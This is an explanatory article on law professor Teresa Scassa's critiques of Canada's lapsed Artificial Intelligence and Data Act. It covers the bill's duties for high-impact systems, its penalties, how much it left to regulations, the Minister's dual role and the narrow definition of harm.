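# Teresa Scassa's critiques of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

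## What was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, and how did Scassa come to criticise it?

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was a proposed Canadian statute that would have set rules for businesses that build, supply or run artificial intelligence systems. The federal government introduced it in June 2022. It was still in committee when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, and it never became law. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, was one of its leading academic critics. In 2023 she recommended that Canada scrap it and start over with a proper consultation.

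### Bill C-27

AIDA was Part 3 of Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022, which François-Philippe Champagne, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, introduced on 16 June 2022. The bill contained two other statutes. Part 1, the Consumer Privacy Protection Act, would have replaced the privacy rules for businesses in the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), which dates from 2000. Part 2 would have created a tribunal to hear appeals from the Privacy Commissioner's decisions and to impose penalties under the new privacy law.

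*Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022), a guide for the Library of Parliament, traces the bill's privacy parts to Bill C-11 of November 2020, which died when Parliament dissolved in August 2021. Bill C-11 did not include an artificial intelligence act.

A Canadian bill must pass three readings in the House of Commons and three in the Senate. At second reading, members vote on the principle of the bill, and a committee then hears witnesses and can change the wording. According to the Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session*, second-reading debate opened on 4 November 2022 and ended on 24 April 2023, when the House approved the bill in two recorded votes, 205 to 109 and 203 to 112. The industry committee held 34 meetings on the bill from 26 September 2023 to 26 September 2024. On 28 November 2023, the Minister sent the committee a set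 of amendments to AIDA. The bill never returned to the full House, and it lapsed when the session closed on 6 January 2025.

### Whom the act would have bound, and to do what

Canada's constitution lets provinces regulate trade within their borders and Parliament regulate trade that crosses them. AIDA therefore attached its duties to a "regulated activity", which had to take place in the course of international or interprovincial trade. In AGORA's unofficial copy of the text, *Digital Charter Implementation Act 2022, Part 3 ("Artificial Intelligence and Data Act")* (2022), clause 5 covered processing or supplying data about human activities in order to design, develop or use an AI system. It also covered designing or developing such a system, making it available for use, or managing its operation.

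Clause 2 defined an AI system broadly, as technology that processes data about human activities at least partly autonomously to generate content or make decisions, recommendations or predictions. The act did not apply to federal government institutions or to products and services under the control of the defence minister or the heads of two security agencies.

A narrower term, the "person responsible" for a system, covered only those who designed, developed, supplied or managed it. A firm that only sold training data would have carried on a regulated activity without being responsible for any system, so it would have escaped the duties to assess and reduce risk. It would still have fallen under clause 6, which required anyone handling anonymized data in a regulated activity to establish measures for how they anonymized the data and how they then used and managed it. This duty applied whether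 or not the AI system was risky, and it covered information that the privacy statute in Part 1 of the package expressly excluded.

Most of the other duties fell on "high-impact" systems, a class whose criteria the 2022 text left to later regulations. The sequence is easiest to follow with an example. Suppose a Toronto company sells résumé-screening software to employers across the country, and suppose the regulations had put such software in the high-impact class. Under the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-27* (2022), the official first-reading text, the company would have had to:

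- assess whether its software was a high-impact system (clause 7);
- establish measures to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm or of "biased output", meaning roughly unjustified discrimination on grounds that human rights law prohibits (clause 8);
- monitor whether it was complying with those measures and whether they worked (clause 9);
- keep records describing the measures in general terms, with the reasons for its assessment (clause 10);
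- publish a plain-language description of the software on a public website, covering its intended use, the decisions or recommendations it was meant to make, and the mitigation measures (clause 11);
- notify the Minister as soon as feasible if use of the software caused material harm or was likely to (clause 12).

An employer that managed the operation of the software would have had to provide its own description of how it actually used the system. Under the record-keeping duty, even a company that concluded its system was not high-impact would have had to record its reasons, and the Minister could have asked to see them.

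The job applicant could not invoke any of these duties. The notice under clause 12 went only to the Minister. In *Regulating AI in Canada*, her main article on the bill, Scassa (2023) points out that AIDA had no procedure for individuals or groups to file complaints about harm they believed they had suffered.

### Orders, penalties and offences

Enforcement began with the Minister, who could issue several kinds of order. He could, without giving a reason, demand the general records from anyone carrying on a regulated activity (clause 13). To demand more detailed records, he needed reasonable grounds to believe that a high-impact system could result in harm or biased output (clause 14). If he had reasonable grounds to believe that someone had broken the rules, he could order an audit at that person's expense (clause 15) and then order changes in response to the audit report (clause 16). He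 could order a company to stop using or supplying a high-impact system if he had reasonable grounds to believe that it gave rise to "a serious risk of imminent harm" (clause 17). He could also order a company to publish information about its compliance, though not confidential business information (clause 18). Once the Minister filed an order in the Federal Court, it became enforceable as an order of that court.

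Scassa describes this oversight as reactive because the Minister could act only with reasonable grounds to believe there had been a contravention. That is correct for audits but too strong for the scheme as a whole, since clause 13 set no such threshold and clause 14 applied where harm was possible, with or without a breach. The audit provision was arguably weaker than she suggests. Her article describes an audit by a third party that the company chose and paid for, but clause 15 also allowed the Minister to order a company to audit itself, provided that whoever did the work met qualifications to be set by regulation.

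A breach of AIDA could lead to prosecution or to an administrative monetary penalty, which a regulator can impose without a criminal trial, but not to both. According to the Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-27* (2022), a statement on the bill's consistency with constitutional rights, these penalties involve no criminal charge or sentencing. Under AIDA, they were meant to promote compliance, and regulations would set the amounts.

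The offences, by contrast, had their maximum punishments in the bill itself. Clause 30 made it an offence to breach any of the duties in clauses 6 to 12, or to obstruct or mislead the Minister or an independent auditor. A company could avoid conviction by proving that it had exercised due diligence. Clauses 38 and 39 dealt with graver conduct:

- possessing or using personal information for AI work while knowing or believing that it came from a crime;
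- supplying an AI system, knowingly or recklessly and without lawful excuse, that was likely to cause serious physical or psychological harm or substantial damage to property, and that did cause it;
- supplying a system with intent to defraud the public and cause substantial economic loss to an individual, where the loss followed.

Prosecutors could proceed by indictment, the more serious route, or by summary conviction, the simpler one.

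| | Breach of duties, or obstruction (clause 30) | General offences (clauses 38 and 39) |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation, on indictment | Greater of $10 million and 3% of gross global revenues | Greater of $25 million and 5% of gross global revenues |
| Organisation, summary conviction | Greater of $5 million and 2% | Greater of $20 million and 4% |
| Individual, on indictment | Fine at the court's discretion | Fine at the court's discretion, prison for up to five years less a day, or both |
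| Individual, summary conviction | Fine of up to $50,000 | Fine of up to $100,000, prison for up to two years less a day, or both |

A company with $1 billion in annual revenue could have been fined up to $30 million on indictment for failing in its duties and up to $50 million for a general offence. Scassa's article treats AIDA's offences as arising from duties attached to a regulated activity. That describes clause 30, but the general offences in clauses 38 and 39 applied to "every person" and to any AI system, whether or not it was high-impact.

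### Scassa's work on the bill

Scassa holds the Canada Research Chair in Information Law and Policy and belongs to the Centre for Law, Technology and Society at the University of Ottawa. She had worked on both data and AI before the government proposed AIDA. In 2020 she and Michael Deturbide published a book on digital commerce law that discusses the origins of PIPEDA. In 2021 she co-edited a volume on artificial intelligence and Canadian law. That year she also published an article with Bradley Henderson and Colleen Flood on whether the law would protect patients from discrimination by biased medical algorithms.

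Scassa's fullest treatment of AIDA is her 2023 article in the *Canadian Bar Review*. The article focuses on why the bill took the form it did, rather than going through it clause by clause. Scassa looks for the reasons in the government's wish for "agile" regulation, its choice to regulate risk in advance, and constraints such as the division of powers between Ottawa and the provinces.

On 29 May 2023 she presented the subject to a conference of Canadian law librarians. Her slides, *Regulating AI in Canada* (Scassa, 2023), again compare AIDA with the European Union's AI Act and a British proposal that relied on existing regulators. They are more neutral than the article and contain no call to withdraw the bill. They also take account of the companion document, an explanatory paper without legal force that Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the Minister's department,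 had published that March.

She then appeared before the House industry committee on 26 October 2023, the same day as her Ottawa colleague Michael Geist. In his letter of 28 November, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) recalled that he had given the committee an overview of his planned amendments on 3 October, and that the committee had agreed on 17 October to wait for the full wording of those on AI. Scassa therefore had to comment on AIDA without that wording, which arrived about a month after she testified.

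### The missing consultation

In her article, Scassa calls the lack of consultation "a major problem" with AIDA. She writes that the bill surprised many people because no public discussion or consultation had preceded it. As part of her evidence, she cites the December 2021 mandate letter, in which the Prime Minister asked the Minister for legislation to advance the Digital Charter, with an emphasis on data protection and fair competition online. The letter's only references to AI concerned standards, international coordination and support for research and innovation. She adds that Canada had had an AI Advisory Council since 2019, but its mandate did not include advising on regulation.

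Some consultation took place before the Act. Charland and colleagues record that the Digital Charter, a list of ten principles that ISED published in 2019, grew out of consultations with many stakeholders that began in June 2018. The Privacy Commissioner also made proposals for regulating AI in 2020. These facts do little to weaken Scassa's complaint, because nothing in this record shows the government asking the public about a separate AI statute before it introduced one. The discussion paper that ISED issued after the Charter was about reforming PIPEDA, and the Commissioner's proposals included changes to that same privacy law. Scassa's claim that there had been no prior public *discussion* is perhaps a little broad, and later in the article she writes more cautiously of an "almost complete lack" of consultation.

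Scassa points to PIPEDA as an example of what a better process might look like. The core of that law was a Model Code for protecting personal information, which many different stakeholders had helped develop through a consultative process at the Canadian Standards Association (CSA) before Parliament wrote it into the statute. The people affected had therefore debated and largely settled the substance before it became binding. With AIDA, the government proposed to pass the statute first and work out most of the substance afterwards. The companion document, reproduced in AGORA as *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*, likewise presents AIDA as "the first step towards a new regulatory system".

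Scassa does not treat PIPEDA as a model in every respect, and she notes that critics later faulted it for weak enforcement. Her use of the example also sits in some tension with the rest of the article, because the Model Code was developed as a standard and she doubts elsewhere whether civil society and the wider public are represented when standards are made. The comparison supports her view that agreement should come before legislation, but it is a weaker guide to who should take part in reaching that agreement.

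Scassa concluded that Canada should scrap AIDA and consult properly on AI regulation. She did not oppose regulation itself, and thought AI was probably well suited to rules that address risk in advance. She wanted Ottawa instead to work with the provinces on common norms, bring stakeholders together, and give more money and power to existing regulators, including the commissioners for privacy, competition and human rights. She also asked the government to consider an independent agency for a scheme like the one AIDA proposed.

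Starting over would have delayed regulation, but Scassa expected the bill to be slow too. In her slides of May 2023, she estimated that the necessary regulations would take at least two years after passage, arriving in late 2025 at the earliest, and that a period of go-slow enforcement would follow.

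## Who would have written the rules, and who would have enforced them?

Scassa made two linked objections to AIDA's structure. The bill left most of its working rules to regulations, which a minister or the cabinet can make without a new vote in Parliament. It also gave enforcement to a minister whose department promotes the AI industry. In her article, Scassa connects these objections through the word "agile", the government's term for its approach. She argued that flexible rules need a regulator that can test and adapt them, and that AIDA did not create one.

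### What the 2022 text left to regulations

AIDA divided the power to make regulations between the Minister and the Governor in Council (in practice, the federal cabinet), and the cabinet had the larger share. Scassa goes through these powers clause by clause.

| What regulations would have settled | Who would have made them |
|---|---|
| Which systems were high-impact, and how a company should assess its own | Cabinet |
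| What measures companies needed to identify, reduce and monitor risks | Cabinet |
| How to anonymize data and manage it afterwards | Cabinet |
| What counted as "material harm" | Cabinet |
| What qualifications auditors needed | Cabinet |
| Which further government bodies the Act would not bind | Cabinet |
| Which further regulators could receive information from the Minister | Cabinet |
| What records companies had to keep | Minister |
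| When and how companies published descriptions of their systems, and what else these had to include | Minister |
| How companies notified the Minister of material harm | Minister |

The cabinet would also have designed nearly all of the scheme for administrative monetary penalties. Regulations would have determined which breaches counted as violations, whether each was "minor", "serious" or "very serious", and whether a week-long breach counted as one violation or seven. The bill also left open the penalty amounts, the procedure and any right of appeal.

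The bill also left open who would impose these penalties. Scassa's slides state that the Minister could, but she is more careful in her article, where she notes that regulations would specify who exercised powers under the scheme. The bill itself specified little more than the penalties' purpose.

Without regulations, much of the Act would have had no effect. Until the cabinet issued the criteria for high-impact systems, no system would have belonged to that class, and nobody would have had to mitigate risks, publish descriptions or report harm. The Toronto company with the résumé-screening software could not have determined from the Act alone whether those duties applied to it.

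Scassa calls the bill "almost a regulatory blank cheque". The "almost" is needed because Parliament would still have voted on the kinds of duty a company could face, the definition of harm and the maximum fines for offences. This part of her case is based on the bill's wording, so it doesn't depend on predicting how anyone would have used the bill.

Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, worried more than Scassa did about burdens on innovation, but he shared her concern about how much the bill left to regulations. In a blog post on AIDA, he accepted that delegation on this scale was not necessarily unconstitutional, because the Supreme Court of Canada has recognised Parliament's broad power to delegate. But he objected that it bypassed democratic debate. In theory, the cabinet could have used AIDA to regulate AI systems that spread harmful speech online or train on copyrighted works.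 The public might then have had about 60 days to comment on a draft, with no parliamentary debate or committee study.

Canadian statutes often leave detail to regulations. Sookman compares AIDA with the Canada Consumer Product Safety Act, which had more than 35 regulations in force under it when he wrote. That law defines a danger to health or safety, and the definition guides what the regulations may cover. AIDA was unusual in giving the cabinet no comparable standard for choosing high-impact systems. On this comparison, the amount AIDA left to regulations was less of a problem than the lack of guidance for writing them.

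The government answered in its companion document of March 2023 (AGORA's copy), arguing that setting the criteria by regulation would allow precision, compatibility with foreign laws such as the EU's AI Act, and updates as the technology advanced. The last reason has some force, and Scassa later gave an example. After the bill died, she told the House industry committee that AIDA appeared in June 2022, generative AI reached the public that November, and the bill "was not prepared" for it, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #27 for Industry and Technology*.

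Still, the need for updates justifies only a power to change the criteria. Parliament could have written a first set into the statute and let the cabinet revise it. Sookman (2023), in *AIDA Companion Document overview and questions*, called the government's paper an "information and marketing document" that did not answer the fundamental criticisms. The government's paper did explain the plan, but it could not bind a later cabinet to follow it.

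### Why Scassa thought the bill was not agile

The preamble to Bill C-27 called for "an agile regulatory framework" to help organisations comply and promote innovation. Scassa traces the term "agile" to a 2001 manifesto by software developers, who valued working software over comprehensive documentation and responding to change over following a plan. The idea spread to business management and then to public policy, where it came to mean regulation that can keep pace with new technology.

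For a fuller account of agile regulation, Scassa turns to a 2020 World Economic Forum toolkit. The Forum describes a cycle in which regulators keep learning about a technology and adapt as it develops. It favours tools that are easy to revise, such as guidance, standards and codes of practice, but accepts that a more rigid legal framework need not hinder agility. That last point matters most for Scassa's argument, because it means that regulators can apply a detailed law flexibly and that making a law vague does not by itself help them learn faster.

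Scassa's main example of an agile tool is the regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator lets companies test new products under its supervision, sometimes relaxing particular rules for them. The regulator sees what goes wrong and can adjust its guidance or requirements before the product spreads. Canada's securities regulators run a sandbox for financial technology, Britain's Information Commissioner runs one for privacy, and Norway's data protection authority oversees one for AI.

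Scassa found nothing in AIDA that set up this kind of experimentation, measurement and feedback. The bill let the Minister issue guidance but, unlike the new privacy statute in the same package, did not provide for codes of practice. In her view, AIDA "simply shifts the responsibility for establishing legal norms from legislation to regulations".

Brenda McPhail of McMaster University, who appeared before the committee alongside Scassa on 26 October 2023, also noticed the gap. She called the sandbox an interesting model and said that "absolutely nothing in the current bill" fostered one, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #92 for Industry, Science and Technology*. A statute can provide for one in a few words, as in a British private member's bill, described by Sookman (2023), that would have given a new AI Authority the job of supporting testbeds and sandboxes.

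The government did promise something closer to Scassa's idea of agility. According to the companion document in AGORA, it would develop and evaluate regulations and guidelines with stakeholders "on a regular cycle" and adapt enforcement to changing needs. The bill required none of this, so a later minister could have dropped it. Scassa was therefore right about what AIDA guaranteed. The bill failed, so there is no evidence of whether ISED would have kept its promise.

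Her argument about agility also supports her second objection less than it seems to. One of her own examples is Health Canada, a government department under a minister, which was setting up a sandbox for advanced therapeutic products. If Health Canada can run a sandbox, an agile regulator needs expertise and suitable powers but not necessarily independence, which has to be justified on other grounds.

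### How long the rules might have taken

Leaving so much to regulations also created a risk that parts of the Act would never take effect. Scassa's example is Canada's anti-spam law, which Parliament passed in 2010 and which began to apply in stages in 2014. The law included a private right of action, which would let people sue violators themselves. Scassa writes that this right could not take effect without regulations, and that the government still had not drafted them twelve years after the law passed.

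The government had set the private right of action to start in July 2017, but the cabinet suspended it that June after complaints that the law was hard to interpret. The example therefore shows a cabinet choosing not to bring part of a statute into force, more than it shows slow drafting. It is still relevant to AIDA, whose penalty scheme could not have started until the cabinet acted.

Her estimate of the ordinary delay involved much less guesswork. The companion document in AGORA set out a schedule for the first regulations:

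- six months of consultation;
- twelve months to draft the regulations;
- three months of consultation on the drafts;
- three months for the regulations to come into force.

That is two years after the bill became law, which matches the estimate in Scassa's slides. She also expected enforcement to start slowly, in line with the government's plan to focus on education and voluntary compliance in the Act's first years. Monetary penalties would have come later, once the system had "sufficiently matured".

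Her earliest date of late 2025 assumed that the bill would pass by about the end of 2023. Even if Parliament had passed it in January 2025 instead of letting it lapse, the first regulations would have come in early 2027 on the same schedule. In a blog post quoted by Sookman, Scassa had wondered whether all the missing pieces would be in place "within this decade". She was speculating, but the government's own timetable left only a few years before the decade ended.

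### The Minister, the Commissioner and the advisory committee

In the same post, Scassa compared the oversight and enforcement scheme to "a rough draft sketched out on a cocktail napkin". Her main concern was that the Minister who would have held the enforcement powers was also responsible for helping the industry grow. She noted that his mandate letter directed him to advance the national AI strategy. The government had committed $568 million to that strategy, according to its companion document.

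Scassa writes that AIDA had "no separation" between the power to make regulations and the power to enforce them. Although there was some formal separation, since the cabinet would have made the most important regulations, it would have meant little in practice. The Minister sits in cabinet, and according to the companion document, a single office in his department was expected to help both develop regulations and administer the Act.

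The AI and Data Commissioner would have headed that office. Clause 33 described the Commissioner as "a senior official of the department over which the Minister presides", whose role was to assist the Minister. The Minister could have delegated all, some or none of his oversight powers to the Commissioner. Scassa concludes that the Commissioner would have had no independence or security of tenure.

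Under AIDA, the Commissioner would have been a member of the Minister's own staff, though the title "Commissioner" suggested something stronger because other federal commissioners have their own agencies and statutory powers. *Federal Government Proposes New Law*, a bulletin on the bill from the law firm Blakes, contrasts the role with that of the Privacy Commissioner, an independent agent of Parliament. The cabinet appoints the Privacy Commissioner to a seven-year term only after both the House and the Senate approve the choice, and early removal requires cause and an address from both chambers. A minister who disliked one of the Privacy Commissioner's findings could not reassign the Commissioner.

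The Privacy Commissioner is independent but has limited powers under PIPEDA, working mainly as an ombudsman who investigates complaints and makes recommendations. AIDA would have given the Minister stronger powers, including orders to stop using a system. But the bill provided only that the Minister "may" use them, and people harmed by a system had no complaints procedure to prompt the Minister to act, so a minister reluctant to act against a growing company could have done nothing.

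The companion document in AGORA gives the government's reasons for keeping the office inside ISED. AI regulation was new and would change quickly, so enforcement decisions would affect policy, and the two needed to work closely together in the early years. Putting the Commissioner's role in the statute would separate it from ISED's other activities and help build a centre of expertise. The document adds that the Public Prosecution Service of Canada would decide on prosecutions, and that the Minister would have no influence over them.

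The safeguard for prosecutions is real, but it would have covered only offences. The Minister would still have controlled audits and orders to change or stop using a system. The argument about the early years is also reasonable, since officials who see how companies respond to a rule are well placed to improve it. But it supports only a temporary arrangement, and the bill included no date or process for making the Commissioner independent later.

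Sookman points out that federal ministers and their departments already regulate food, drugs, hazardous products and consumer safety in a somewhat similar way. He adds that those laws define what they regulate much more fully, and that privacy and human rights work differently. He also doubted that ISED had the expertise and capacity to follow such a fast-moving field. His comparison is a useful check on stronger versions of Scassa's complaint, such as the law firm McInnes Cooper's (2025) claim that a civil servant as commissioner was "out of line with Canadian norms". Canada has more than one norm, and AIDA dealt partly with product safety, which ministers often regulate, and partly with discrimination, which an independent commission regulates.

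The bill also let the Minister appoint an advisory committee, which the companion document presented as one way to bring in outside expertise. Scassa thought it might add only "a gloss of independent input". AIDA did not specify who should sit on the committee, provide for a chair with a fixed term or require any reports. The Minister could choose whether to publish its advice, so the public might never have learned that he had ignored a warning about a particular kind of system.

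All of these features appear in the text of the bill. Scassa's broader worry is that a department responsible for promoting AI would regulate it too gently. That is a prediction, and her article gives no example of ISED favouring a company in this way, but she could show a conflict between the Minister's roles without one. Legislatures create independent regulators partly because the public cannot easily tell whether a decision not to investigate was fair.

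Many others wanted more independent oversight. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *AI Oversight, Accountability and Protecting Human Rights* called for a commissioner who answered to Parliament and an independent tribunal to impose penalties. CIPPIC, an internet law clinic at the University of Ottawa, asked for an independent regulator, and The Dais' *Submission on the Proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* raised the same concern. Among lawyers in private practice, David Young told the industry committee that the Commissioner should be "independent, absolutely, and appointed by Parliament", and Alexander Jarvie of the firm Davies called some independence from the ministry "imperative", in testimony on openparliament.ca. Businesses also had reason to care about independence because, as Sookman notes, AIDA gave them no express right to appeal an order to stop using a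 system.

### Scassa's alternatives

Scassa's two remedies, an independent agency and stronger existing regulators, could be combined. She was also open to empowering an existing agency instead of creating a new one. The regulators she wanted to strengthen included those for transport, health and finance, which could also experiment with sandboxes. AIDA let the Minister pass information to several existing regulators when he suspected a breach of another law, but she notes in her slides that it did not increase their powers or resources.

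For discrimination, Scassa suggested a more active role for the Canadian Human Rights Commission, which already had experience with the grounds of discrimination that AIDA borrowed from human rights law. Sookman also favoured strengthening the Commission, but noted that in the private sector its governing statute covers only federally regulated businesses, such as banks and airlines. Most employers using the Toronto company's résumé software would fall under provincial human rights law instead. He proposed extending the Commission's jurisdiction and working with the provinces on matching changes. That would have required several governments to agree, whereas AIDA could have applied directly to the software company because it traded across provincial borders.

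Funding was another difficulty. According to openparliament.ca, Michael Geist told the committee at the October 2023 hearing that the Privacy Commissioner sometimes took 12 to 18 months to issue findings because of a lack of resources. New duties without new funding would have made the wait longer.

The government also argued, in the companion document, that many sensitive uses of AI fell outside the remit of any sectoral regulator, and that people harmed by a biased system might never know they had grounds for a complaint. This is a good argument against leaving everything to existing regulators, but not against creating an independent agency, which could have overseen the same uses of AI as the Minister and begun investigations without waiting for a complaint.

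Scassa later put more emphasis on coordination. In her testimony after AIDA's failure, she said Canada already had considerable AI regulation, but it was fragmented and hard for the public to see. If oversight stayed with existing regulators, she said, the government would have to consider whether they needed new powers and had enough resources. According to openparliament.ca, she also proposed a national coordinating body to keep the rules coherent and encourage federal and provincial governments to align them. It could also serve as an ombudsman for Canadians' concerns about AI systems in government and business.

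## Which AI systems and which harms would the Act have reached?

AIDA's main duties would have applied only to high-impact systems and addressed only the harms the bill defined. Scassa objected that the 2022 text gave no criteria for identifying those systems and defined harm too narrowly. She also found large gaps in who the Act would have bound. Some of those gaps were due to the constitution, but the government could have avoided the others.

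### A class of systems without criteria

Scassa's slides quote the 2022 definition of a high-impact system as one that "meets the criteria for a high-impact system that are established in regulations". No such regulations existed, so the definition had no content. Green Party MP Elizabeth May cited it in the House of Commons as an example of the bill's "great deal of tautology", according to openparliament.ca.

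The companion document, in AGORA's copy, offered seven factors that the government would consider in writing the criteria:

- evidence of risks to health, safety or human rights, including from unintended uses;
- how severe the harm could be;
- how widely people use the system;
- what harm has already occurred;
- whether people can realistically opt out;
- economic or social imbalances, and the age of the people affected;
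- how well another law already regulates the risks.

The document also named kinds of system the government was interested in, including tools that screen people for jobs or credit. The Toronto company with the résumé-screening software would therefore have had reason to expect regulation, but could not have been sure of it. The factors had no weights or thresholds, and for this software they conflict. Job applicants can rarely opt out of an employer's screening, which favours regulation, but human rights law already prohibits discriminatory hiring, which counts against regulation. Sookman also noted that these factors would only "be among" those the government used.

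Other critics disagreed about the remedy. The Dais wanted the factors in the statute itself, with a minimum list of high-impact systems that regulations could extend. The Women's Legal Education and Action Fund, in a brief to the committee, objected to having a cut-off at all. It proposed that duties to reduce harm should apply to every AI system, and that regulations should vary those duties by type of system.

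The European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021, lists high-risk uses in the statute itself. According to Scassa's slides, the list included recruitment, credit scoring and admission to schools. There are exceptions, such as systems that perform only a narrow procedural task. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, according to *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Software that ranks applicants by evaluating their personal data would therefore normally be high-risk.

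The EU has since postponed the duties attached to its list. The amending regulation appeared on 24 July 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' bulletin *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The EU delayed them partly because companies needed technical standards and guidelines before they could comply. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the EU only gained time and left excessive demands on high-risk systems in place.

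The European experience therefore weakens the case that a detailed statute would have brought working rules quickly, but it still supports Scassa's complaint about AIDA's scope. A company selling recruitment software in Europe can see its product listed in the EU's AI Act while it waits for the standards, whereas a Canadian company could not have known whether AIDA's main duties would ever apply to it.

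### AI as a risk to manage

In her article, Scassa attributes much of AIDA's design to the fact that it is risk regulation, which makes companies assess and reduce possible harm in advance. She relies mainly on Margot Kaminski, an American law professor who has studied this approach to AI. Kaminski sorts the tools of risk regulation into precautionary measures, risk assessment and mitigation, and monitoring after a product reaches the market. AIDA required assessment and monitoring but contained no bans or licences.

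Kaminski gives several reasons why the approach suits AI. People who sue over a faulty system have to show that it caused their loss, which is difficult and expensive when the algorithm is complex and the company can claim trade secrets. Some harm is also hard to express in money. Scassa gives the Canadian example of class actions over privacy and data breaches that failed because the plaintiffs could not prove loss or causation. Rules at the design stage can protect everyone a system will affect without requiring individuals to assert their rights, and they give regulators some ability to address dangers that nobody has yet identified.

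But Kaminski also warns that risk regulation is not neutral. Calling discrimination a risk treats some of it as an expected result of a useful activity, and large harms to a few people can then look small beside benefits to society. Scassa concludes from this that AIDA accepted harm and bias for the sake of innovation, up to the undefined level of "high impact". Almost any law short of a ban accepts some risk, so we learn little about AIDA in particular from that conclusion. Her stronger point is that Parliament would have accepted this trade-off without knowing where the cabinet would set the limit.

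Scassa also draws on Robert Baldwin and Julia Black, two British scholars of regulation. They hold that how regulators describe a risk shapes how they measure and manage it, and that ideology, resources and public expectations influence the description. Scassa suggests that the Digital Charter had led Canadians to expect rules about data, and that AIDA therefore focused on discriminatory bias and the risk of someone re-identifying people in anonymized data.

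Scassa offers no direct evidence of what the drafters were thinking, but AIDA's text did not require data to be accurate or suitable for its purpose. According to her slides, the EU proposal required training data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". ISED's companion document listed validity and robustness among the principles that would guide AIDA's duties, but left it to the regulations to put them into effect.

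### Whose harm counted

AIDA defined harm as physical or psychological injury, property damage, or financial loss suffered by an individual. Scassa argues that this definition left out harm to groups and harm that is hard to measure. If a biased system keeps many members of a minority out of work, each may lose wages, but the community may also suffer continued poverty and alienation. She finds it odd that the bill emphasised measurable harm, since one reason to regulate risk is that harm is hard to measure.

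Scassa compares the Act with the federal government's own Directive on Automated Decision-Making. An assessment under the Directive must consider the rights, health and economic interests of "individuals or communities", as well as equality, dignity, privacy, autonomy and the sustainability of ecosystems. The government had therefore already addressed a wider range of harms in the rules it wrote for itself.

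The Directive guides an assessment, while AIDA's definition also affected when the Minister could shut down a system. A narrower definition makes sense where the consequences are severe, because a company needs to know what conduct to avoid, but it makes less sense for the duty to look for risks in advance. The bill could have used a broad definition for assessments and a narrow one for orders.

Scassa's claim about measurability is also a little too broad, since AIDA covered psychological harm, which is often hard to quantify. The objection about groups is stronger. A witness told the industry committee that some harm is "only evident when assessed at a population level", and said the definition would miss harms such as election interference and environmental damage (openparliament.ca). In *Digital rights advocates say Ottawa’s AI law still needs work—or a do-over* (Hemmadi, 2023), the researcher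 Christelle Tessono similarly observed that a tool can affect a whole community even when its harm to any one person is hard to identify.

The government answered that AIDA dealt with collective harm through its separate concept of biased output. In the companion document, it called the bill the first Canadian legal framework to address systemic bias in commercial AI and said that harm spread across a group would count as more severe. This second argument treats harm to a group as harm to many individuals, so it does not address damage to an election.

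The government had a better case on discrimination. The definition of biased output, which Charland and colleagues reproduce, covered content or decisions that disadvantaged an individual "directly or indirectly and without justification" on a prohibited ground. Investigators usually detect indirect discrimination by comparing groups, so a company looking for it would have had to examine its results in aggregate. Another witness, quoted by openparliament.ca, wanted the bill to cover proxies, meaning neutral-looking facts that stand in for race or sex. The word "indirectly" arguably covered them already, and the companion document gave it that meaning.

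But only some of the bill's provisions covered biased output. The duty to reduce risks and the Minister's power to demand detailed records applied to both harm and biased output, while the duty to notify the Minister and the Minister's power to stop a system depended on harm alone. Discrimination would have triggered neither the duty to notify nor the power to stop a system unless it also caused an individual one of the listed harms. This gap makes Scassa's objection matter in practice, though her article does not spell that out.

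### No banned uses and no complaints

Unlike the EU proposal, AIDA did not ban any type of AI system. Scassa notes that the EU's choice of bans caused some controversy. In comments on the Canadian bill, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2022) called for bans on social scoring by the state and on systems that exploit people who are vulnerable because of age or disability.

AIDA's other powers were a poor substitute for a ban. The offence of supplying a dangerous system applied only after serious damage, and the Minister could order a system stopped only when harm was imminent. A ban would have removed the need to investigate each system, but it would not have solved every problem the Centre raised. AIDA did not apply to federal institutions, so a ban on state social scoring would not have covered them.

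Scassa attributes the bill's lack of a complaint process to its focus on preventing harm, and notes that the EU proposal likewise gave individuals no rights they could enforce. But risk regulation can include complaints. The final EU Act lets people complain to a national regulator, and Scassa points out that data protection law combines complaints with preventive duties.

Bill C-27's new privacy statute is a closer example. Charland and colleagues explain that it would have let people complain to the Privacy Commissioner and, after a finding against a company, sue for damages. It would also have given people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions about them. That right would have helped few job applicants, because federal privacy law covers them mainly at federally regulated employers such as banks. Still, the government combined prevention with individual rights in the privacy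 part of the bill and left those rights out of the part about AI.

### Who fell outside the Act

AIDA's stated purposes closely followed Parliament's power over trade that crosses borders. Scassa explains that AIDA could not simply copy PIPEDA, which applies when an organisation handles personal information in the course of commercial activity. AIDA's duties began during design and development, before a system had any customers. She therefore expected its application to depend on whether the company operated for profit and had customers outside its home province or country.

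If the Toronto company had sold its software only in Ontario, AIDA's regulatory duties would probably not have applied. If it had sold the software across the country, coverage would have depended on the buyer. The table covers the case where regulations had classified the software as high-impact.

| Buyer | Duties on the Toronto company | Duties on the buyer under AIDA |
|---|---|---|
| Employer trading across provincial borders | Yes | Yes, if it managed the system's operation |
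| Employer trading within one province | Yes | Probably none |
| Provincial ministry | Probably, unless regulations excluded the ministry | Probably none |
| Ordinary federal department | Probably | None, though the Directive might apply |
| Department of National Defence | None for a product under the defence minister's control | None |

The constitution limited how far the Act could reach local businesses and provincial governments. Scassa notes that the courts have not always made the boundaries of federal power clear. In 2020, the Federal Court of Appeal upheld the federal anti-spam law under the trade power. That year, the Supreme Court of Canada also upheld a federal law against genetic discrimination, by five votes to four, under Parliament's criminal law power.

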